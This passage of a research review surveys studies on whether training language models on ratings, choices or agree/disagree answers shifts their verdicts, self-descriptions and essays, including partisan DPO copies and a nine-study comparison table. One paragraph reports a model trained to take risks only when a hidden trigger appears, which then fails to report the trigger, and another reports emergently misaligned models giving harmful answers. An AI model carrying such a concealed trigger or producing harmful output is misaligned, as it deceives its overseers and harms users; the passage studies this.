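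| Benevolence | 500 | 3.48% | 9.04% | 13.98% |
| Universalism | 500 | 3.62% | 8.17% | 14.55% |
| Weighted average | 2,838 | 5.08% | 10.58% | 18.50% |

Five of the seven values transferred to the verdicts in all three models, which is good evidence that rating training can change more than ratings. But most shifts were modest. Even Qwen3's average shift of 18.50 percent means that only about nine percentage points of probability moved from one side to the other.

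Qwen3's lead also depends on a single value, Security. Its gain of 60.66 percent there means that at least 30 percentage points of probability moved. Without Security, the averages would be 3.9 percent for Falcon3, 10.2 for Llama and 9.5 for Qwen3.

Raising the ratings had much less effect than lowering them. When Nie and colleagues raised the target value's ratings to 6, the average scores across all ten values were −0.61 percent for Falcon3, −3.61 percent for Llama and −2.11 percent for Qwen3. Negative scores here mean a shift in the intended direction. The models had already rated most values highly, so the training had little room to raise them.

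### The failure on Conformity

The Conformity training lowered the models' survey ratings of that value as intended, by 2.32 points in Falcon3, 1.88 in Llama and 3.13 in Qwen3. But all three models' judgments of the Reddit posts moved slightly in the wrong direction. A model can therefore learn to rate a value much lower without applying the change when it judges a conflict.

How far the models moved in the wrong direction depends on the scoring. Nie and colleagues repeated the calculation with a weight of 0 for the remaining verdict instead of 0.5. Falcon3's score on Conformity rose from −3.58 to +1.69 percent, Qwen3's rose to −0.60, and Llama's fell slightly to −2.70. The two Falcon3 scores imply that the remaining verdict lost about 10.5 percentage points, slightly more of which went to the expected side than to the other. Only Llama clearly moved the wrong way under both scorings, so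 "no transfer" is a safer description of the overall result than "reverse transfer".

The wording of the statements seems to explain much of the failure. Of the Conformity statements, 74.5 percent contained a word associated with restraint, such as "follow", "obey" or "rules", and only 20.0 percent contained a word associated with action, such as "choose" or "pursue". Nie and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the statements as things a person actively does, then repeated the training. The gain rose to 3.55 percent for Falcon3, 2.81 for Llama and 2.03 for Qwen3.

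Rewriting in the other direction weakened transfer for values that had transferred well. After GPT-4o turned active statements about Benevolence into static ones, Llama's gain fell from 9.04 to 1.32 percent. For Universalism, Qwen3's gain fell from 14.55 to −11.76 percent. GPT-4o had instructions to preserve the value, but an active version of a statement about following rules may still express something other than conformity.

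If the same pattern holds for political opinions, training on survey questions could also transfer poorly. A proposition such as "The death penalty should be legal" describes a policy, not something the speaker does, so it is closer to the static wording that transferred poorly.

### DPO, steering and a set of games

Nie and colleagues also tried DPO and activation steering, the method Rimsky and colleagues studied, which adds a vector to a model's activations. Both methods used pairs of statements, one for a value and one against it. The table shows the average probability gains on the Reddit posts. The two steering rows differ in where the researchers added the vector.

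| Method | Falcon3 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.08% | 10.58% | 18.50% |
| DPO | 1.13% | −3.59% | 0.29% |
| Steering, attention output | 0.09% | 0.72% | 1.18% |
| Steering, whole block | −0.75% | 0.96% | −0.41% |

SFT had the largest effect in every model, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because SFT trained the models on ratings while DPO trained them to prefer one sentence over another. Nie and colleagues report the drop in survey ratings only for SFT, so the DPO copies may never have acquired the intended values. DPO can change opinions under other conditions, since Weeber and colleagues used it to shift both choices and summaries.

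A second test used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based adventure games in which the model picks a numbered action in each scene. The prompt includes an instruction to complete achievements and earn points. Copies with lowered Achievement ratings scored lower than the control-tuned model, by 7.30 points for Qwen3, 3.08 for Llama and 9.55 for Falcon3. We would expect this drop if the training made the models pursue success less, but also if it only made them worse at the games.

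Lowering Power raised Qwen3's game score by 6.64 points but reduced Llama's by 2.21 and Falcon3's by 5.20. A measure of power-seeking stayed level for Qwen3, rose for Llama and fell for Falcon3. Nie and colleagues point out that their statements about power mostly concern legitimate influence, wealth and recognition, whereas the games measure harmful ways of gaining power.

Neither test had the model write free-form text. The Reddit test compared the probabilities of three short labels, and in the games the model replied with a single integer, the same kind of answer it had given in training. The results therefore show transfer to new tasks with fixed answers. Nie and colleagues leave open-ended advice, dialogue and long-form writing to future work.

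### From risky choices to self-descriptions

A self-description is closer to free-form text because the model has to put a disposition into words. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested self-descriptions in *Tell Me About Yourself* by training models on made-up scenarios that each offered a risky option and a safe one. The correct answer was either always the risky option or always the safe one, and no example labeled either option as risky. The researchers then asked the models about themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that described its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries as "Risk-seeking".

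The model could not have copied that description from its training data, which contained only choices, and the prompt included none of its earlier choices. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) consider two explanations in *Self-Interpretability*. The model may have some access to its own tendencies, or training it to take risks may also have trained it to describe itself as a risk-taker. Either would mean that training on choices carried over to how the model describes itself.

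Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B, and its self-descriptions also changed. They found that adding one fixed vector to the activations in a single layer had much the same effect as fine-tuning. The words most closely associated with the vector from the safe training included "cautious", "lowering" and "reductions". The training apparently pushed the model toward a general idea of caution, which affected both its choices and its self-descriptions.

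But a model can learn a more complicated pattern of choices without being able to describe it. When the researchers trained the model to take risks only if a trigger appeared in the prompt, it followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples, but it was worse than the untrained model at reporting that it had such a trigger.

A second repetition, by Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, used Gemma-2-9B. All of the model's answers about risk counted as accurate descriptions of the trained preference. But the questions required very little writing. One was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", to be answered in a single word, and another asked for a number from 0 to 100. The researchers give no score for the untrained model, which might already have preferred one of the words. The closest thing to a control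 comes from a different model, in which vectors learned from insecure code produced the risk-seeking description only 10 to 11 percent of the time.

### Reporting how much each feature counts

Plunkett and colleagues ran a better-controlled test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between pairs of one kind of item, such as condos or refrigerators. The items differed on five features, and the researchers assigned each character a random weight between −100 and +100 for each feature. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights.

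After training, the researchers estimated from new choices how heavily the models weighted each feature. These estimates closely matched the intended weights, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighted each feature, and these reports had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the estimated weights. The untrained models' reports had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the same weights, so common sense about condos cannot explain the trained models' higher correlations.

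Training on choices changed what the models reported, but the reports were much less exact than the choices. A correlation of 0.54 accounts for about 29 percent of the variation in the weights. Further training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75, which suggests that part of the gap arose because the models had difficulty reporting preferences they had already learned.

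Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. They still doubt that such results show a model monitoring its own internal states, because it could have stored the information during training and recalled it. That objection matters much less here than it does for claims about introspection, since a stored self-description could also influence an essay.

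### When descriptions and behavior separate

Other experiments show that a model's self-description and its behavior can change independently. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) added vectors to the activations of four models as they played two gambling games or filled in personality and risk questionnaires. Vectors built from a model's own choices in a game changed its play in all 16 combinations of method, model and game, but barely affected its questionnaire answers. Vectors built from descriptions of personality or of risk-taking people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations but did not change play in any.

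This seems to conflict with the single vector that changed both choices and self-descriptions in Gemma 3. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues trained on many different scenarios, while Kocielnik and colleagues took each choice vector from one game. Those vectors kept only 7 percent of their effect in the other game, so they probably captured a way of playing more than a general attitude to risk. If so, training opinions on a wide range of questions should be more likely to change a model's prose than training on a narrow set, though neither study tested this.

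In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without five common ingredients, such as garlic and butter. The share of dishes for which it listed none of the five rose from 4 to about 90 percent. But when Agarwal asked the model which ingredients it would avoid that a traditional chef would use, it named an average of 0.16 of the five after supervised fine-tuning, down from 0.48 before training. The model learned from recipes rather than choices, so this is only indirect evidence about opinion training.

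A model's self-description can also change more than its writing does. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained GPT-4.1 models on wrong answers to trivia questions. This made their free answers to other prompts more harmful, and the models also rated themselves as more harmful. Retraining on correct answers lowered the self-ratings from 0.62 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the harmfulness of the answers fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The harmfulness score stayed higher partly because it counts the worst of ten answers to each prompt. Still, the self-ratings alone would have overstated how much the writing had improved.

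### Why an essay might still be balanced

The Reddit question requires a verdict, and "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" is about the model itself. An essay on whether the death penalty should be legal requires neither a verdict nor a self-description, and a good response may simply present both cases. A model trained to pick "for" might therefore describe itself as a supporter of the death penalty and still write a balanced essay, because earlier training taught it to treat public disputes evenly.

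Experiments support two parts of this explanation. Training on ratings or choices can change how a model judges conflicts and describes itself, at least for everyday values and attitudes to risk. Some models also write balanced texts by default, as GPT Chat Latest did on most of the propositions in the Swedish election study. But that study involved no opinion training, so it doesn't show that this default can hide a trained opinion.

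To test that directly, a researcher could ask the same trained model, in separate conversations, to pick a side, describe its own view, and write an essay with no assigned side. If training changed the first two answers but not the essay, the researcher could then ask for an essay defending whichever side the model finds more convincing. An essay on the trained side would suggest that the model had left the opinion out of the first essay because it tends to write balanced ones. If the new essay still didn't favor that side, training probably didn't change the opinions in the model's longer writing.

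A model could also write a balanced essay because it uses partly separate internal processes for choosing and for writing. The gambling experiments support such a separation between actions and questionnaire answers. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the layers where vectors most strongly affected risk ratings came earlier than the layers where they most strongly affected risky choices. These experiments used steering instead of training and concerned risk instead of politics, so they make the explanation plausible for essays but do not test it.

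The simplest possibility is that the trained shift is too small to notice. In the invented loan example, the probability of blaming the author rose from 0.20 to 0.28, but the most likely verdict stayed the same. If essays shifted by the same amount, the number taking the trained side would rise from 20 to 28 out of 100, and a researcher who compared only one essay from before training with one from after would probably see no change.

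## Which models and training methods show a gap

Of nine studies that trained opinions, values or habits into a language model mainly through fixed answers, only four checked whether the model's open answers also changed. They changed in three of these studies, while Jo saw no difference in the fourth. The other five tested the trained models only on further choices. They still show how easily different models pick up a trained opinion, which matters because an essay can't express an opinion that the training never instilled.

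### Democratic and Republican copies of three models

If politically different users choose different chatbots, and each company trains on its own users' feedback, the chatbots may diverge politically. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, tested part of this idea with DPO. They trained one copy of a model on feedback from a simulated audience that was 90 percent Democratic, and another on feedback from an audience that was 90 percent Republican. They did this five times each for Qwen2.5-1.5B, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, whose names give their size in billions of weights.

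The training questions were the 500 OpinionQA items with the largest partisan differences in a pool of 1,078. For each question, the starting model wrote eight candidate replies of up to 60 tokens. Each reply had to open with "Selected option:" and the label of one option. Simulated Democrats preferred a reply whose option was the most popular among real Democrats and rejected one whose option was the least popular. Simulated Republicans did the same with Republican opinion.

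This comes close to one-sided training. If only 52 percent of real Democrats chose an option, every simulated Democrat still prefers it as long as no other candidate is more popular. The 10 percent from the other party probably made little difference, since Dierking and colleagues found that a three-quarters majority in the preference data was enough to make a model's choices almost entirely one-sided.

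On 160 held-out questions that also had large partisan differences, Qwen's two copies picked different answers 40.9 percent of the time, compared with 12.1 percent for Mistral's and 20.6 percent for GPT-OSS's. Even perfect training would not have produced 100 percent, because the two parties sometimes favor the same option. For example, if 70 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans favor one option, both copies learn to pick it.

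These percentages are not choice shifts, because they count every difference between the copies, including differences that run against the feedback. To measure direction, Törnberg and colleagues gave each answer a margin, the share of Democrats who chose it minus the share of Republicans who did:

m(a) = s_D(a) − s_R(a).

The directional gap is the average margin of the Democratic copy's answers minus that of the Republican copy's. It was positive in all 15 runs, which is good evidence that the feedback pushed the models in the expected direction. But the gap was small. The rates used in the paper's simulation of a market of competing chatbots imply gaps of about 0.024 to 0.045. If Qwen's copies had the larger gap, the margins of their answers were about 11 percentage points apart on the questions they answered differently (0.045/0.409). Many of these differences may have been between neighboring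 options, such as "very" and "somewhat", that appeal to the two parties almost equally.

Weaker training, with one pass through the data instead of two and a third of the learning rate, had much less effect. The copies differed on 3.1 percent of the questions for Qwen (five questions) and 3.8 percent for Mistral (six). GPT-OSS received only the stronger training. The implied directional gap under weak training was 0.011 to 0.012, at least a quarter of the gap under strong training, even though Qwen's copies differed on only about a thirteenth as many questions. Much of the disagreement added by stronger training therefore probably had no clear partisan direction.

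Some of the difference between copies may also be chance. The main experiment can't rule this out because no two copies received the same mix of feedback. A side experiment with the even smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, run only once per setting, gives a rough idea of how much chance contributes. Two copies that drew all their feedback from the general population still differed on 3.8 percent of the questions, compared with 31.9 percent when each learned from its own audience.

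### How far the partisan lean spread

An alternate prompt kept the questions and options but changed the instruction and the response format. The copies still gave different answers, but the directional gap weakened for GPT-OSS. A lean that weakens when only the instruction and response format of a multiple-choice prompt change is unlikely to appear in an essay.

Qwen's lean carried over to policy areas left out of its training more consistently than Mistral's or GPT-OSS's. Törnberg and colleagues removed one policy area at a time from the training and tested the copies on that area alone. Qwen's copies still differed on 39.8 percent of the questions under the original prompt and 33.7 percent under the alternate one. They kept about two-thirds of the directional gap with one prompt and more than four-fifths with the other. Mistral's lean carried over reliably only to economic policy and welfare,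 and the direction of GPT-OSS's differences varied with the area and the prompt. Some of these tests were very small. The one on foreign policy had only eight questions.

Despite its low figure, Mistral did learn partisan answers in an exploratory run, in which the researchers trained one copy of each model on feedback from both parties, with the user's party stated in the prompt. Mistral then answered Democrats and Republicans differently on 19 to 24 percent of held-out questions, compared with only 3 to 4 percent for Qwen. This kind of learning would not show up in essays if the request didn't mention the user's party.

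The models could write up to 80 tokens per test question, but the researchers extracted only the selected option and excluded replies without a valid one. They never scored open text, so it is unknown whether the Democratic and Republican copies would write different essays.

### Survey shares, a citizen assembly and written reasoning

The same limit applies to the main tests of SubPOP, a dataset that Suh and colleagues built to train models on the answers of particular groups. It contains 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs, each made up of a group and its distribution of answers. They trained four models with 7 to 70 billion weights, then compared the probabilities the models gave to each answer option with real answers in OpinionQA and in the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

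In OpinionQA, training reduced the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers from 0.173 to 0.106 for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and from 0.138 to 0.094 for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3. Two random samples of the same respondents would be about 0.031 apart, so training removed a little under half of the avoidable distance. These results are about the distribution of probabilities across answer options, which is what matters for the intended use of helping researchers try out survey questions before asking people.

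In Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, the target came from a simulated citizen assembly.

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and two universities asked Llama-3.1-8B which of two outcomes it would prefer, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and required it to reply with A or B. For each question, a larger model played six citizens with profiles drawn from US census data, and the researchers trained Llama to match the share of votes each option received. Llama's agreement with the simulated citizens' majority on held-out questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent.

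Those held-out questions were mostly new pairings of states of the world that the model had already seen in training. There were only 373 states and 10,196 training questions, so each state appeared in about 55 questions on average. The test shows that the model learned a consistent ranking, but it is easier than a test on new states.

The training also included a second loss term that would tend to hold essays in place:

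Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) − h⁰ₗ(x)‖².

Here x is ordinary instruction-following text, and hₗ and h⁰ₗ are the activations in layer l of the trained model and the starting model. The term penalizes any change in how the model processes everyday requests. If training left the model's essays unchanged, this penalty could be the reason, so the result would be weak evidence about training on letters in general.

Mazeika and colleagues ran one test without listed options. They asked questions such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and counted how often it named the option it had ranked highest in forced choices. It did so 36.6 percent of the time before training and 30.0 percent afterwards. This rate measures how well free answers match forced choices, not whether either changed. Both could have changed together, or the training might not have affected preferences about paintings at all.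 The researchers did not test policy essays, and their evidence that political bias decreased comes from forced choices.

Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) made written argument part of the training in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*. They trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss candidates, 6 German parties and 21 US survey respondents. Each model had to write a short rationale before choosing an answer. After SFT on example arguments, they used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several replies to a question and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

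The reward depended on the final choice, the layout and the length of the rationale, but not on what the rationale argued. However, GRPO adjusts the probability of the whole reply, so arguments that tend to lead to the rewarded choice also become more likely. The training therefore affects the model's prose directly, unlike training on a letter alone.

The main results still score only the final choice, and the rationales appear as examples. On the Swiss questions, the best model reached a macro-F1 (a measure of accuracy that weights each answer option equally) of 70.7, compared with 50 for random guessing. Before training on the answers of one right-leaning American, Llama 3.1 8B wrote an objection to unequal chances in life. Afterwards, it wrote that some inequality provides incentives, and answered yes. Berdoz and colleagues report that the arguments generally fit the final answer, as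 we would expect when the model writes the argument first and then has to choose. That doesn't show which side the model would take in an essay with no choice at the end.

None of these papers found that a trained opinion stayed out of essays, but the lack of such a finding should not count as evidence for or against transfer.

### Agree-or-disagree training and short political statements

The best evidence on political text comes from Weeber and colleagues, who mainly wanted to know whether opinions trained into a model in English would also appear in German, French, Spanish and Italian. They took 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning sentences from party manifestos in seven English-speaking countries and asked the model whether it agreed with each. They showed it each sentence twice, once with each order of the answers, which gave 20,000 training examples.

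Agreement was the preferred answer half the time for both the left-trained and the right-trained copy, so the model had to use the content of the sentence rather than always agree. After training, its choices shifted in all five languages, so it had not just learned to react to particular English words.

Unusable replies became more common outside English. In French they rose from about 2 to 13.5 percent, although the two figures are averages over different sets of models.

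In the open test, the models had to write "an opinionated short statement" on 12 contrasts, such as rehabilitation versus punitive justice. Some prompts named one side of the contrast, and others described prioritizing one side over the other, in both directions. The models wrote 30 statements for each prompt. The right-trained copies leaned left less strongly, and the left-trained copies leaned further left than the untrained models on nearly every issue.

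Training on very short answers did carry over to political prose here. The size of the effect is harder to judge because the scores are shown in charts, and a mildly favorable statement counts the same as a wholly favorable one.

### The nine studies compared

The table lists what each study trained and what it then measured. "Not measured" means the study's main tests did not score free-form text for the trained opinion.

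| Study | Model and size | Trained output | Target | Method | Result for fixed answers | Result for free-form text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo | Llama-3.2 1B | Letter | Public's answer distribution | SFT on answer shares | Closer to the public on held-out questions | No visible change on two policy prompts; stance not scored |
| Rimsky and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Letter | One side of seven behaviors | SFT | Large shifts for most behaviors | Moved for most behaviors, usually less than choices |
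| Weeber and colleagues | Phi-3.5 3B, Llama-3.1 8B | Agreement or disagreement | Left or right | DPO | Moved left or right on most issues | Short statements moved in the trained direction |
| Dierking and colleagues | Llama-3.1, at least 8B | Option sentence | One side of cultural questions | SFT, RLHF | Almost all on the trained side after SFT | Short answers moved strongly toward the trained side |
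| Nie and colleagues | Falcon3 7B, Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B | Rating from 1 to 6 | One value lowered | SFT, with DPO on sentences | Ratings fell; verdicts moved modestly | Not measured |
| Törnberg and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B, Mistral 7B, GPT-OSS 20B | Short reply that opens with an option label | Mostly one party's favorite answers | DPO | Copies differed on 40.9%, 12.1% and 20.6% of questions | Not measured |
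| Suh and colleagues | Four models, 7B to 70B | Letter | Answer distribution of a named group | SFT on answer shares | Much closer to survey answers | Not measured |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Llama-3.1 8B | Letter | Vote shares of a simulated assembly | SFT with a penalty on other changes | Agreement rose from 73.2% to 90.6% | Not measured; one test of free answers against the model's own ranking |
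| Berdoz and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Magistral 24B | Rationale and choice | One person's or party's answers | SFT, then GRPO | Macro-F1 up to 70.7 on Swiss questions | Not measured; rationales shown as examples |

### Why the null result has no single explanation

Jo's study and the one by Dierking and colleagues reached opposite results, but they differ in at least five ways: the model's size, the trained output, the target, the subject matter and the scoring of the replies. Comparing the two studies therefore can't show which of these differences caused the opposite results, or whether several did.

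In the other two studies of free text, Rimsky and colleagues found that training on single-letter answers shifted open-ended answers, and Weeber and colleagues found that training on political questions shifted political statements. So neither single-letter answers nor political subjects are enough on their own to keep a trained stance out of prose. The combination might still be enough, because none of the four studies trained a model on single-letter answers favoring one side of political disputes and then scored the text it wrote.

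Jo's study differs from all three positive studies in its very small model, its distribution target and its lack of a stance score. Adding a stance score would be the easiest change, since it requires no new training. If it showed that the stance of Jo's replies had moved, the disagreement with the other studies would largely disappear. Otherwise, the model's size and the distribution target would remain as possible causes.

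The studies also differ in training strength. Jo's training moved the choices much less than the one-sided SFT by Dierking and colleagues. Strength can matter a lot even within one model, as the weak condition in Törnberg and colleagues shows. An essay test after that condition would probably have found nothing for Qwen, because its choices had barely moved.

### Letters compared with option sentences

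Training on option sentences would plausibly transfer to essays more than training on letters, because only the sentences put the position into words. The available numbers are consistent with this but do not establish it.

In the study by Rimsky and colleagues, which used copies trained on answer letters, the ratio of the difference in text between opposing copies to the difference in their choices ranged from 0.10 to 0.66 across five behaviors. In the study by Dierking and colleagues, which used copies trained on sentences, the ratio averaged about 0.70. The highest ratio for letter training was almost as high as the average for sentence training, and the studies also used different models, judges and subjects.

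Copying can't be the main reason the sentence-trained models wrote in favor of the trained side. The free-answer prompts covered held-out questions and left out the options, so the models had no option sentence to repeat. They may still have learned to start answers with words, such as "I would", that make them more likely to commit to a side.

The word "agree" is an intermediate case because it has a stable meaning, unlike "A", but doesn't name a policy. Weeber and colleagues found transfer with it, which suggests that the trained answer needn't state the opinion if the model must understand the question to answer correctly. In the study by Törnberg and colleagues, replies could contain more text after the option label, so open answers from those models would be especially useful for this comparison.

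Training can also work in the reverse direction. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on brief first-person reactions. The models later chose the matching belief more often, by 14 to 24 percentage points.

### Model size, model family and method

How readily a model takes on trained choices does not simply rise or fall with its size. In Törnberg and colleagues' study, the smallest of the three main models, Qwen, changed most, the middle one least, and the largest fell in between. The three models come from different families, so they differ in more than size. They may also have received different amounts of training. Each starting model wrote its own eight candidate replies to a question, and if all eight chose the same option, that question provided no training pairs. A model that varied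 its answers more would have received more training, which may partly explain why Qwen changed most.

The models Suh and colleagues trained ended up almost equally close to the survey answers, although the largest was about ten times the size of the smallest. Nie and colleagues found large differences between three models of similar size, though Qwen3's lead came mostly from one value. Both results are for fixed answers. None of the four studies of free text scored two sizes of model from the same family, so it is still unknown whether larger models show a smaller gap.

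The training method doesn't distinguish the null result from the positive ones either. Open-ended answers changed after SFT, RLHF and DPO, and Jo's training, which produced the null result, was also a form of SFT.

Results also depend on whether a model is trained toward the left or the right. Weeber and colleagues found that right-leaning training moved models' choices further, but Berdoz and colleagues found that models trained on right-leaning people generally reproduced those people's answers less accurately. Both can be true, because a model can move a long way toward a position without reaching it. When Berdoz and colleagues reversed every answer of the Swiss candidates, the scores for right-leaning candidates improved but stayed below the original scores for left-leaning ones. The models' lean before training may therefore not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

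The evidence on text also comes from a narrow range of models. In the four studies, the uninstructed open answers came from versions of Llama and from Phi-3.5, all released by 2024. Current frontier models are far more capable and have been trained differently on political neutrality, so the link between their multiple-choice answers and their essays could be stronger or weaker.
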